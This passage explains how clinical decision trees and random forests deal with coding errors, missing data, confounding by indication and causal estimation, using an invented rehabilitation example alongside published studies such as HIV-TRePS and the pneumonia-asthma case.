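The tree never uses the stroke code, so an error in it cannot change the recommendation. A wrong walking code changes the recommendation for each of the 50 patients who do not prefer home, but not for the other 50. If 10% of walking codes are wrong, an average of five in 100 recommendations change, three from rehabilitation to home and two from home to rehabilitation.

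A hospital can repeat this test with the error rates from its own chart reviews, and also after shifting all of a ward's codes in one direction. If nurses have time to confirm only some walking scores, they should begin with patients who do not prefer home. For these patients, the screen can show the score behind the advice, for example "walking score 06, entered Monday", so the doctor can compare it with how the patient walks today.

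## Handling missing data

Somebody can check a wrong code, but a missing entry is harder to notice because the software may already have replaced it with a 0.

### What an absent code can mean

A patient's record may contain no diabetes code because the patient does not have diabetes, because nobody measured their blood sugar, or because a doctor who knew about the diabetes coded only the broken wrist that brought the patient in. A 0/1 input for diabetes is 0 in all three cases.

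The more reliably staff enter a diagnosis code, the more its absence lowers the chance of disease. If 20 of 100 patients have diabetes and staff code only half of them, 10 of the 90 patients without a code still have the disease, so an absent code lowers the chance of diabetes from 20% to 11%.

Developers usually treat an absent diagnosis code as absence of the disease. They have little alternative, since doctors rarely code that a patient does not have a disease. *A Random Forest Approach for Dealing with Missingness* (Etoeharnowo, 2020), a master's thesis on Dutch family doctors' records, did this for diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* (2024) adopts the same rule for diagnoses. Developers can also add other evidence, such as a prescription for insulin or the number of recent visits.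 A tree can then separate a patient with no diabetes code after ten visits from one whom the hospital has never seen.

Missing test results, mobility scores and answers to questions are easier to deal with because the record can show that they are blank. The developer should keep the blanks visible until somebody decides how to handle them.

### A wish that nobody recorded

The most common mistake is storing a blank as "no". In the hypothetical hospital, a nurse asks patients whether they would prefer to recover at home. For a patient who needs help walking and prefers home, the tree gives a 0.45 probability of rehabilitation and recommends home.

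Suppose the nurse doesn't ask. The yes/no field in the database defaults to "no", so the software treats the patient as not wanting to go home. The probability rises to 0.87, and the tree recommends inpatient rehabilitation. Nothing on the screen shows that the patient's wish is unknown.

If nurses skipped the question for half of all patients, about 10 of the 20 who need help and prefer home would get different advice. These errors would all be in the same direction, because the default can only turn a "yes" into a "no".

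Training on records with the same fault solves only part of the problem. If half the wishes to go home were missing from the training data, the leaf for "needs help, does not prefer home" would contain 40 patients instead of 30, and about 76% of them would have gone to rehabilitation. That probability would be right on average for the group, but the system would still recommend rehabilitation for the ten patients whose wish to go home was missing.

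A separate "not asked" value prevents the false entry, but the developer still has to decide how the tree should handle that value. The best choice depends on why the answer is missing.

### Three types of missingness

Statisticians distinguish three types of missing data. The examples come from *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025).

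| Type | What the gap depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the patient | A device fails, so nobody takes the measurement |
| Missing at random | Only facts that are in the record | Staff score consciousness more often in intensive care than on other wards, and the record shows the ward |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, or other facts outside the record | Patients in severe pain decline to rate their pain |

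The name "missing at random" is misleading, since the gaps follow a pattern. It means only that the recorded facts account for the pattern.

A developer cannot tell the second type from the third using the data alone, because the test would require the missing values, so the developer has to ask the staff. In the invented hospital, nurses might forget the question on busy days (the first type), skip it for patients with a stroke code (the second), or avoid it when they expect the patient to insist on going home (the third). Forgetting belongs to the first type provided that busy days have nothing to do with which patients are on the ward.

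Missingness is informative when the absence of a value helps to predict the outcome. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a family doctor who does not measure a patient's cholesterol because the patient's risk of heart disease seems low. Patients without a cholesterol result may then have a better outlook than patients with one, whatever the result was.

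### Does the timing of a test predict more than its result?

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. They used 272 common laboratory tests, one at a time, to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later.

For 233 of the tests (86%), whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test had lower survival for 211 of these tests and higher survival for the other 22, including cholesterol tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine checkups.

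The team then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind). For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction based on age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). When the team predicted readmission within 30 days instead, timing was better for 56 of 70 tests (80%).

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal, with survival rates of 93.0% for a low count and 91.4% for a high one. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient.

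Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple regression models, not forests, and each model included only one kind of test. A model that also includes diagnoses and drugs would probably gain less from the timing of tests. They also warn that ordering habits differ between hospitals and change over time.

Later studies have found similar patterns. In the Dutch records, average cholesterol was 5.21 both in patients who later had a heart attack, stroke or similar event and in those who did not. But doctors had measured it in 29% of the first group and only 16% of the second. The first group was almost ten years older on average, which probably explains part of the difference in measurement rates.

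Researchers can also mistake testing habits for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, describes an apparent daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. A later analysis showed that the rhythm arose at least partly because staff tested sicker patients more often. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a 2026 study, treated testing habits as a source of bias and used control analyses to measure how much they contributed to its neural network's predictions.

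### Dropping patients or filling in a typical value

The simplest method is to train only on patients with complete records, but this can discard most of the data. If each of 20 inputs is missing for 5% of patients, independently of the others, only 36% of patients have complete records.

Dropping patients with missing data is safest when the gaps are completely random. In hospital records, the patients who remain are often sicker than average, because sicker patients tend to have more data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Those with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and drug orders on almost seven times as many. Dropping patients also does not solve the problem of missing data in a new patient, whom the hospital cannot exclude.

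Another simple method is to replace each blank with the median or the most common value. This assumes that patients with a missing value resemble those with a recorded one. In the Dutch records, the average systolic blood pressure among patients with a measurement was 144, compared with 129 in the general population. Filling the gaps with 144 would record many healthy people as having high blood pressure. The comparison is not exact, because the study sample was limited to ages 35 to 85 and included extra patients who later had heart attacks or strokes.

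*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, 2019) shows that replacing missing values with a constant, such as the mean, can lead to the best possible predictions if the missingness is not informative and there are unlimited training data. Hospitals, however, have limited data, and their missingness is often informative.

The method can also repeat the original failure. Of the 50 invented patients who need help to walk, 30 do not prefer home. If the software fills in the most common answer in this group, it records "does not prefer home" for a patient nobody asked and assigns that patient a probability of 0.87.

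### Adding a "missing" marker

A missing marker is an extra yes/no input that shows whether a value is blank. It lets the tree treat "not asked" as a separate group. The method assumes that values will be missing for the same reasons in clinical use as in training.

When that holds, markers for missing values can work well. Etoeharnowo trained forests to predict heart attacks, strokes and similar events within five years, using records in which about 80% to 87% of the blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar values were missing. Forests with markers reached an AUC of 0.70, while forests that used estimates of the missing values reached 0.65 or 0.66. A forest trained only on whether a doctor had taken each measurement, not on the results, also reached 0.70.

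Gao and colleagues found a smaller advantage with a regression model. They predicted bloodstream infections in 30,862 periods when patients at a Belgian hospital had a catheter in a large vein. The best AUC was 0.782 with markers, 0.776 with median or most common values, and 0.768 with values estimated by regression.

Markers are less useful when few values are missing or the gaps carry little information. On a data set of hepatitis patients with far fewer gaps, the Dutch forest that used only which values were present had an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.87 or 0.88 for forests that used estimated values. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) reports no overall benefit from markers in a simulation of repeated visits by older adults.

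The main danger is that clinicians change which patients they measure. Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients in which those at low risk were less likely to be measured, so about half had no recorded value. He trained regression models on these patients and applied the models to 20,000 new ones.

| Gaps among the new patients | AUC with a marker | AUC with multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 0.70 | 0.62 |
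| Half the values missing at random | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| No gaps | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Multiple imputation, explained below, estimates the missing values. When values were missing in the original pattern, the marker model did better than a model trained and tested on complete data (0.66), because the gaps reflected a risk factor not in the data. When the gaps were random, the marker model did little better than chance. When every patient had a value, it ranked patients normally but overestimated their risk by an average of 10 percentage points.

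An ordinary management decision can change what a missing value means. Gao and colleagues describe nurses who make an entry only when they find a problem. If the hospital then requires them to tick a box after every check, a missing entry no longer indicates a healthy patient.

### Surrogate splits and the better branch

Trees also have their own methods for handling missing data, such as surrogate splits. For each split, the algorithm looks for another input that divides the patients in nearly the same way, to use when the original input is missing. Therneau and Atkinson's program does this.

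In the invented data, the stroke code is the best substitute for the walking score. Thirty patients have a stroke code and need help walking, and 40 have no stroke code and don't need help, so the two inputs agree for 70 of 100 patients. Preference agrees with the walking score for only 60. If a patient has no walking score, the tree uses the stroke code instead and chooses the wrong branch about 30% of the time.

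Surrogate splits, which use a related input in place of a missing one, rely on the inputs being related in the same way in patients with and without missing values. They fail if no other input is closely related, or if the substitute is missing too. For example, a patient who has not yet seen the physiotherapist may have no score for either walking or getting out of bed. If no surrogate can be used, the program sends the patient down the larger branch.

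Another approach, called "missing incorporated in attribute", learns during training which branch patients with a missing value should follow. At each split, the algorithm tries these patients on one side and then on the other, and keeps the version with the larger gain. It can also try splitting patients with a value from those without one. Josse recommends this method for trees because it can handle missing values whether or not their absence is informative.

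Suppose nurses did not ask 10 of the 30 patients who need help and do not prefer home about their preference, because these ten were too confused to answer. Nine of the ten went to rehabilitation. The gain is 0.083 if the algorithm groups them with the patients who do not prefer home, but only 0.030 if it groups them with those who do. It therefore places patients with no recorded preference in the first group, where the probability of rehabilitation is 0.87.

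This is sensible as long as answers are missing because patients are confused. If a night shift later skips the question because it is short-staffed, alert patients who want to go home will also get a probability of 0.87.

### Estimating the missing value

Imputation estimates a missing value from the patient's other data. It works best when values are missing at random, because the recorded data then explain why they are missing. No method can recover a missing fact, such as a patient's wish to go home, from data unrelated to it.

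The missForest method uses random forests to estimate missing values. It first fills the gaps with rough values, then trains a forest to predict each incomplete column from the others, replaces the rough values with the predictions, and repeats the process. Gao and colleagues tested a version that saves these forests for use on new patients. It was hardly better than simpler estimates, probably because the relationships between the input variables were simple.

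Another version, rfImpute, is a function in the statistical program R. *A novel integrated molecular and serological analysis method*, a study of people who live with leprosy patients, describes how the function works. rfImpute first fills each gap with the median or the most common category and trains a forest on the completed table. It then measures how similar two patients are by how often they reach the same leaf, and replaces each estimate with an average weighted towards similar patients. But rfImpute requires every patient's label, so it cannot fill a gap for a new patient whose outcome is unknown.

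A single estimate filled in for a missing value looks as certain as a real measurement. Multiple imputation avoids this by creating several copies of the table, each with a different random draw from the plausible values, and combining the results. For an invented patient who needs help and whose wish is unknown, about 60% of the copies would contain "does not prefer home" and 40% "prefers home". The average probability would be 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.45, or about 0.70.

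*Developing clinical prediction models*, a 2024 guide, describes multiple imputation as the approach experts usually recommend for training, though a single estimate of each missing value can also perform well. Standard multiple imputation uses the outcome to estimate missing inputs, which is impossible in live use. Omitting the outcome made no clear difference in the Belgian data, where inputs and outcome were only weakly related, but it can distort a model when the relationship is stronger.

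### Do random forests handle missing data by themselves?

Whether a random forest handles missing data automatically depends on the software, although random forests are often described as doing so. The original randomForest package for R stops with an error if the training table contains missing values, so the developer has to fill them in or remove them first.

In 2016, a user complained in *Missing data and decision trees* that the trees in scikit-learn, a popular free Python library, did not accept missing values. According to the current documentation, scikit-learn's forests do accept them and learn at each split which branch to send them down. The guide to trees adds that only some combinations of tree and algorithm can do this. A program that used to stop with an error may therefore run without one after an update.

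Software that accepts blanks still needs a rule for an input that was never blank in training. When such an input is missing, scikit-learn has sent the patient down the branch with more training patients. In the invented tree, that is the branch for "does not prefer home", so a patient with no recorded preference again gets 0.87. In a discussion on scikit-learn's GitHub page, a developer proposed choosing a branch at random instead, with probability proportional to its number of training patients. Averaged over many trees, this would give about 0.70.

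Before relying on the software's handling of missing data, a developer should test the exact version that the hospital will run. A few test records with values deliberately left blank are enough to show whether the software stops, fills in a value or follows a branch without one.

### Training separate forests for missing inputs

If a clinic never has a certain measurement, the developer can train a forest without it. Revell, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this in *2021 update to HIV-TRePS* for a system that predicts how patients with HIV will respond to a new combination of drugs after their treatment has failed.

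Researchers trained twelve sets of random forests on large international data sets. Two sets used all the baseline measurements. The other ten left out the genotype (a test of the virus's genes that can reveal drug resistance), the time on therapy, the CD4 count (a measure of immune cells), or some combination of them. Some sets predicted whether treatment would control the virus, and others predicted the change in the amount of virus in the blood.

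| | All inputs | Some inputs left out |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for controlling the virus | 0.89 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| Average error in the change in virus, on a log₁₀ scale | 0.65 to 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Missing data therefore lowered AUC by between 0 and 0.11, depending on what was missing. Even the complete forests predicted the amount of virus only roughly. On the log₁₀ scale, an error of 0.65 means the prediction is wrong by a factor of about 4.5, and an error of 0.75 by a factor of about 5.6.

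A missing genotype may matter little if other inputs contain similar information. Resistance often develops during earlier treatment, so a list of past drugs can partly replace the genotype test. An earlier random forest study, *Antiretroviral Therapy Optimisation without Genotype Resistance Testing* (2010), used treatment history in this way.

Training a separate forest for each pattern of missing inputs works when there are only a few predictable gaps, such as a test that a clinic cannot afford. It is impractical when any input may be missing, because the number of possible patterns doubles with each added input and exceeds a million with 20. Most of those patterns would have too few patients to train a forest.

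### One new patient at the bedside

In live use, the software has to fill in missing values for one patient at a time, without knowing the outcome. It cannot calculate a median from one patient, so it has to store the median from the training data, which covers thousands of patients with known outcomes. Any forest or regression model that estimates missing values also has to be fitted during training and stored.

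Developers often overlook missing data. Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 models for predicting catheter infections. For 11 of the models, the developers did not report how much data was missing or how they had handled it. None of the developers discussed what to do about missing data in live use.

Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated 600 situations with regression models. They conclude that if the live system will fill gaps by a certain method, developers should use that method in both training and testing, because otherwise the test gives a misleading picture of live performance. If staff must complete every input before the model runs, multiple imputation that includes the outcome is the best choice for gaps in the training and test data. But when the gaps depended on both the missing value and the outcome, every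 method of filling them produced some error.

Studies sometimes handle missing data differently in training and testing. *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity*, a 2023 study of diabetes treatment, used missForest to fill gaps in the training data but tested the models only on patients with complete records. Its results therefore do not show how well the models would work for patients with missing data.

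Live records usually have more missing values than historical ones because some results have not yet arrived. Limiting the training data to values stored by the time of prediction guards against label leakage and also gives the training data realistic gaps.

### When the system should give no advice

Software may return a prediction even when every input value is missing. In *Why does RandomForestClassifier in scikit-learn predict even on all-NaN input?*, a programmer reports that a random forest did this.

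A simple safeguard is to run the model with each possible value of the missing input. If the recommendation stays the same, the gap doesn't matter for this patient. If it changes, the software should withhold its advice and ask for the missing fact. For the invented tree with three leaves, the results are:

| Missing | Known | Possible probabilities of rehabilitation | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
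| Preference | Needs help to walk | 0.45 or 0.87 | Ask the patient |
| Preference | Walks alone | 0.10 | Home |
| Walking | Prefers home | 0.10 or 0.45 | Home |
| Walking | Does not prefer home | 0.10 or 0.87 | Check how the patient walks |

The average of 0.70 from multiple imputation would hide the problem in the first row. That average leads to a recommendation of rehabilitation, although the answer to one short question could reverse the recommendation.

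The same check works for a forest. Ten missing yes/no inputs have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can usually test quickly. For a numerical input, the developer can try several values across the plausible range. Some combinations will be unrealistic, so the software may withhold advice more often than necessary. It should also give no advice if a patient's pattern of gaps was rare or absent in the test data, because nobody knows how accurate the model is for such patients.

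A system that withholds advice when data are missing can miss patients who are ill. In the leprosy study, both the doctors and the forest considered one participant healthy in 2011. The doctors diagnosed the participant in 2012, but the forest could not assess the case that year because the participant had not had the necessary laboratory tests.

The screen should distinguish "not assessed" from "low risk". If the software displays only warnings, a patient it could not assess looks the same as one who is safe to go home. The hospital should also record how often the system gives no advice and for which patients, since those with few earlier visits are likely to have the most gaps in their records.

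## Moving from a prediction to a treatment recommendation

The software can predict a patient's risk from a complete and correct record, but that prediction is not yet a treatment recommendation. For example, a clinician cannot tell from a 14% risk of an unplanned return whether a stay on the rehabilitation ward would lower that risk. Developers can derive recommendations from past records in three ways, each of which needs different data.

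| Method | What the model predicts | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | What past clinicians would have chosen | Patients' inputs and the clinicians' decisions |
| Ranking | The outcome under each option, so that the software can put the options in order | Inputs, treatments and outcomes, with enough similar patients on every option and a record of why clinicians chose it |
| Effect estimation | How much one option improves the outcome compared with another | The same as for ranking, preferably from a trial that assigned treatments at random |

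Data for imitating doctors' decisions is the easiest to find, because hospitals record nearly every decision but often lose track of patients afterwards. The tree grown from the 100 invented patients imitates doctors, because its labels are their decisions.

### Imitating past decisions

In *A Decision Support System to Facilitate Identification of Musculoskeletal Impairments*, Chia, Fischer and colleagues (2020) trained random forests to imitate clinicians at a children's hospital in Melbourne. The patients had cerebral palsy, a group of disorders caused by a brain injury around the time of birth. Many of these children develop tight muscles and twisted leg bones that make walking harder, and surgery can correct some of these problems. To help plan the surgery, the hospital's gait laboratory records the child walking with markers on the legs and produces 24 graphs of joint angles and forces.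 Clinicians compare the graphs with the findings of a physical examination. This is hard because an abnormal graph can have several causes, and a single muscle or bone problem can distort several graphs.

The team converted the angle curves into 49 yes/no inputs, such as whether the foot turns inward, and added measurements from the physical examination. The surgical data came from 384 gait analyses of 309 children. The team trained one forest per operation and counted each leg as a separate case. Among legs that had a given operation, sensitivity is the share for which the forest also proposed it.

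| Operation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the thigh bone | 78% | 78% |
| Rotating the shin bone | 67% | 89% |
| Lengthening a calf muscle | 67% | 80% |
| Lengthening an inner thigh muscle | 64% | 79% |
| Moving a hamstring tendon | 73% | 83% |
| Moving a tendon at the front of the thigh | 75% | 88% |

The forests therefore missed between 22% and 36% of the operations that clinicians had chosen. Their probabilities were still slightly more accurate than those of a logistic regression for all six operations. The forests' true accuracy may be a little lower, because the team apparently resampled legs at random, so data from a child's left leg could help predict the operation on the right one.

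All the children in the surgical data had an operation within two years of the analysis. The data leave out children whose doctors decided against surgery, so the forests can help doctors choose between operations for a child who is going to have surgery, but not decide whether a child needs it.

The walking curves mattered less than the team had expected. A feature from the curves was among the most important inputs for only one of the six operations, rotation of the thigh bone. Clinicians may rely mainly on the physical examination, or the 49 yes/no inputs may have lost too much of the curves' detail.

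Chia and colleagues want to show junior clinicians what experienced colleagues would have decided on similar data. The screen shows a probability and up to five of the most important inputs. They acknowledge that the forests also learn past mistakes and would not suit another hospital. They suggest that several hospitals could use this limitation to find out where their practice differs, by each training a forest on their own decisions and running the same child's data through all of the forests.

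### Why agreement with clinicians is weak evidence

Developers often test a system's advice by counting how often it matches what doctors decided. Much of this evidence comes from cancer care, where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists meet to agree on a treatment for each patient. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies that compared software with such teams, with guidelines or with ordinary practice. Eight of the studies tested decision trees, most of them written by hand from guidelines. In seven of the eight, the tree agreed with the team for 81% to 99% of patients. The review reports only 45.1% agreement for the eighth, a tree for a common skin cancer, and attributes this to facts the tree left out, such as other illnesses and details of the tumour.

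Some of the high figures depend on generous counting. The 99% from a prostate cancer study includes the 5.4% of patients whose team chose a treatment that the tree listed only "for consideration". For melanoma, partial matches make up 19 of the 97 percentage points. A study of the Dutch system Oncoguide left out 16.6% of cases because patient information was incomplete.

The software and the team can also disagree without either being at fault. In another Oncoguide study, the guideline had no recommendation for 92% of the patients on whom the tree and the team disagreed. Teams also departed from the advice because a patient was joining a clinical trial or had other serious illnesses.

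Even a strict and complete count of agreement between the software and the doctors would not show whether the advice was right. Suppose there are two possible treatments, the doctors choose the better one for 80 of 100 patients, and the software recommends the doctors' choice for 90. If the ten disagreements all fall among the patients whom the doctors treated correctly, the software recommends the better treatment for 70 patients, ten fewer than the doctors. If they all fall among the doctors' mistakes, it does so for 90, ten more than the doctors.

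A system's agreement with doctors can also fall when its advice stays the same. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which is not a tree model, ranked cancer treatments using American guidelines and expert opinion. Its recommendations initially matched those of South Korean doctors for 64.2% of patients with advanced bowel cancer. After South Korean health insurance began to cover a newer class of drugs, the figure fell to 20.3%, because doctors switched to the new drugs while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy.

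When a team sees the software's advice before deciding, any agreement between them partly reflects the software's influence, so it no longer counts as two independent opinions. After French breast cancer teams began using OncoDoc2, a guideline-based decision tree, the share of their decisions that followed the guideline rose from 79.2% to 93.4%. That increase may well have been good for patients.

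Three studies of Watson also compared survival. In stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But doctors are less likely to give the standard treatment to patients who are frail or have advanced disease, and those patients tend to die sooner whatever treatment they receive. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the survival results with caution and note that agreement between doctors and Watson does not necessarily mean the advice is correct.

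### Ranking drug combinations: HIV-TRePS

The recommendations of a model trained on outcomes can differ from past doctors' choices for a good reason. One of the most widely used examples was HIV-TRePS, a free website that ranked HIV drug combinations by predicted success. The HIV Resistance Response Database Initiative launched it in 2010.

People with HIV take several drugs at once, commonly three. If the amount of virus in the blood rises despite treatment, the doctor must choose a new combination from some 30 drugs, and the virus may already resist several of them. In rich countries, the doctor usually orders a genotype test, which finds mutations in the virus, and a fixed set of rules links those mutations to likely drug resistance. Many clinics elsewhere cannot afford the test.

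The forests learned from treatment-change episodes. Each episode describes one patient at the moment when a doctor replaced a failing combination, together with the result of a later blood test. Revell, Khabo and colleagues (2016), in *Computational models as predictors of HIV treatment outcomes for the Phidisa cohort*, list the 42 inputs of the version that needs no genotype:

- the amount of virus in the blood, from a test no more than eight weeks before the change
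- the CD4 count, from no more than 12 weeks before
- 20 yes/no inputs for the drugs the patient had ever taken
- 19 yes/no inputs for the drugs in the new combination
- the number of days from the change to the follow-up test

The team labeled an episode a success if the follow-up test, 4 to 52 weeks after the change, found fewer than 50 copies of the virus per milliliter of blood. They trained ten random forests on 22,567 episodes and averaged their probabilities.

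The new drugs are inputs, so the software could predict the outcome of treatments that nobody had prescribed. It kept the patient's other 23 inputs fixed, filled in the drug columns for one combination after another, and sorted the combinations by their predicted probability of working. It counted a combination as likely to work if that probability was above a threshold chosen during development.

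In *2018 update to the HIV-TRePS system* (Revell, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the forests had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 with a genotype and 0.81 to 0.82 without one. Fixed rules for interpreting a genotype had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.63, but the forests also used the patient's treatment history and viral load. The forests without a genotype were trained on up to 50,000 episodes and those with one on 18,000, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the value of the genotype. *Antiretroviral Therapy Optimisation without Genotype Resistance Testing* gives a cleaner comparison on a separate European database. Forests that used treatment history predicted success at 24 weeks with an AUC of 0.834 with a genotype and 0.821 without one.

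Accuracy fell for patients from outside the regions that supplied most of the training data. In *Potential Impact of a Free Online HIV Treatment Response Prediction System*, Revell, Alvarez-Uria and colleagues (2013) tested an early version of the system in India. Its training data came mainly from patients in North America, Western Europe, Australia and Japan. The later version tested in South Africa had some southern African episodes in its training data.

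| Version | Test patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 800 cases from the same countries as the training data | 0.77 |
| 2013 | 206 cases from India | 0.64 |
| 2016 | 1,000 cases from the same sources as the training data | 0.80 |
| 2016 | 100 of these, from southern Africa | 0.78 |
| 2016 | 402 South African soldiers and family members | 0.72 |

For each of the 402 South African patients, the forests found a combination of locally available drugs with a higher predicted chance of success than the one the doctor had prescribed. This is limited evidence that the alternatives would have worked better, because the prescribed treatments that the forests predicted would work did so only about 43% of the time. The forests predicted success for 67% of the 121 patients whose treatment worked (about 81 patients) and for 38% of the 281 whose treatment failed (about 107).

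Picking the highest of many predictions also exaggerates the benefit. Suppose 20 combinations all have a true success rate of 60%, and each prediction is typically off by 10 percentage points, independently of the others. The highest predicted rate will then be about 79% on average, although that combination is no better than the other 19. Errors for similar combinations are usually related, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it.

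Nobody can observe what would have happened to these patients on the other combinations. Revell and colleagues wrote in the Indian study that showing a clinical benefit would ideally require a randomized trial. Experienced HIV doctors had found the system useful in two small pilot studies. In its closing statement, the HIV Resistance Response Database Initiative reports that thousands of professionals used the system for tens of thousands of patients, but cites no trial of patients' outcomes.

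The group withdrew the system in March 2024 because HIV drugs had become so effective and easy to take that far fewer doctors needed help choosing them.

### Outcomes that are harder to rank by

HIV suits this method unusually well because a blood test shows within months whether the treatment worked, and because doctors have tried many drug combinations on similar patients.

Cancer records seldom contain such a clear label. Shahid and Farooq (2025), in *Boosted Random Forests for Predicting Treatment Failure of Chemotherapy Regimens*, used records from a system sold by their company. They trained boosted forests, in which each small forest concentrates on the errors of the ones before it, to predict whether doctors would stop a chemotherapy plan. The AUC was between 0.855 and 0.919 for five types of cancer. But about 30% of the stops were changes of drug, dose or schedule, and only 34% followed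 growth of the cancer or side effects and other health problems. Switching a patient to a better plan therefore counts as a "treatment failure", and software that ranked plans by this prediction would partly favor those that doctors tend to leave unchanged.

Ranking also fails for options that few similar patients have received. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve Chronic Disease Care* (2021) describes a diabetes tool at the University of Utah that has a separate model for each change of treatment, such as from the drug metformin alone to metformin plus a second drug. The models combine two kinds of regression and are not forests. If the records contain too few patients who made a given change at a similar blood sugar level, the tool gives no prediction for it.

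The developers also trained a random forest for comparison. In one simulated example, the forest's predicted chance of reaching the blood sugar goal hardly changed once the starting level was above 8.5%, although the goal should become harder to reach as the starting level rises. Each tree makes the same prediction for every patient in a leaf, so where there are few past patients, quite different people may get the same prediction.

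### Confounding by indication

The factors that lead doctors to choose a treatment often affect the outcome too. The resulting distortion, called confounding by indication, can make a dangerous condition look harmless or a useful treatment look ineffective.

The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that a rule-learning program linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, but it reflected the care these patients received. Doctors considered them so vulnerable that they usually admitted them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with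 asthma often seek help sooner.

Suppose that 20% of patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, that intensive care lowers this to 5%, and that 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. A model trained on records of patients treated this way predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma. If the hospital then treats everyone with a predicted risk below 8% at home, it sends home the patients who most need intensive care.

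Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care and 5% is the correct prediction for them. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a health insurer could use such a model as it is, but a doctor could not use it to decide on treatment.

The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team judged them too risky to use. The team could have corrected the asthma error, but it had no way to find similar errors that nobody had thought of, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women if they too had received extra care. It instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but let people see and change the weight.

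Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the pneumonia patients with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs. The model showed the same pattern for asthma, and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. It was easier to read than a random forest and no less accurate, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846. The forest probably learned the asthma pattern too, but the pattern is much harder to see in hundreds of trees. Deleting the asthma column from the forest's data might not remove the pattern, because the trees could partly reconstruct asthma from wheezing and chronic lung disease.

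Confounding can also reverse the ranking of two treatments. Suppose the hospital recorded which of the 100 invented patients could walk unaided three months later.

| Walked unaided after three months | Sent to rehabilitation | Sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Needed help at the start | 21 of 35 (60%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Walked alone at the start | 5 of 5 (100%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| All patients | 26 of 40 (65%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |

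The patients sent home did better overall because doctors had sent most of the weaker patients to the ward. Among patients with the same walking ability at the start, those on the ward did better by 20 percentage points. A forest can make this fairer comparison if its inputs include both the first walking score and the place of care.

A model cannot adjust for a factor that influenced the doctor's choice of treatment if nobody recorded it. If doctors tended to send home patients who had an energetic spouse, and such patients recover better anywhere, going home would look more effective than it is. Adding more patients or more trees would not correct this. The Utah developers acknowledge that factors missing from their models may distort the predicted success of each drug, and that they had not yet used the standard statistical adjustments.

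### Causal trees and forests

The software can predict the outcome under each option and subtract one prediction from the other to estimate the benefit. Small errors in the two predictions can add up to a large error in that estimate. If the prediction for rehabilitation is 4 points too high and the one for home is 4 points too low, the estimated benefit is wrong by 8 points, which may be as large as the benefit itself.

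Causal trees, which Susan Athey and Guido Imbens described in 2016, address this by choosing their questions differently. An ordinary tree looks for groups with different outcomes. A causal tree looks for groups in which the treatment makes a different amount of difference. Suppose a trial assigns patients at random to rehabilitation or home, with these results:

| Share who later walk unaided | Rehabilitation | Home | Benefit |
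|---|---|---|---|
| Needs help to walk | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| Walks alone | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Stroke code | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| No stroke code | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

A tree that predicts who will walk unaided would first split on walking, because the outcomes of the two groups are 40 points apart. That split is useless for choosing a treatment, because treatment benefits both groups equally. A causal tree would split on the stroke code instead. Within each leaf, it estimates the benefit as the average outcome of the treated patients minus that of the others. The usual version chooses the splits with one part of the data and estimates the benefits with another, so that chance differences that influenced the choice of splits do not also exaggerate the estimated benefits.

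A causal forest averages many such trees to estimate the benefit for an individual patient. The forest is again too complex to read, so developers sometimes summarize it with a policy tree, a short tree with a recommended treatment at each leaf.

These methods reduce confounding only under certain assumptions. The data must include every important factor that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and no one can confirm this from the data alone. Each kind of patient must also have had a real chance of receiving either treatment. The invented records do not meet this condition, because none of the 20 patients who walk alone and do not prefer home went to rehabilitation. There is therefore no evidence of how they would have fared on the ward. The treatment must be roughly the same for everyone who receives it, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, as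 it can when the ward is full. Assigning treatment at random in a trial solves the first two problems for the patients who take part.

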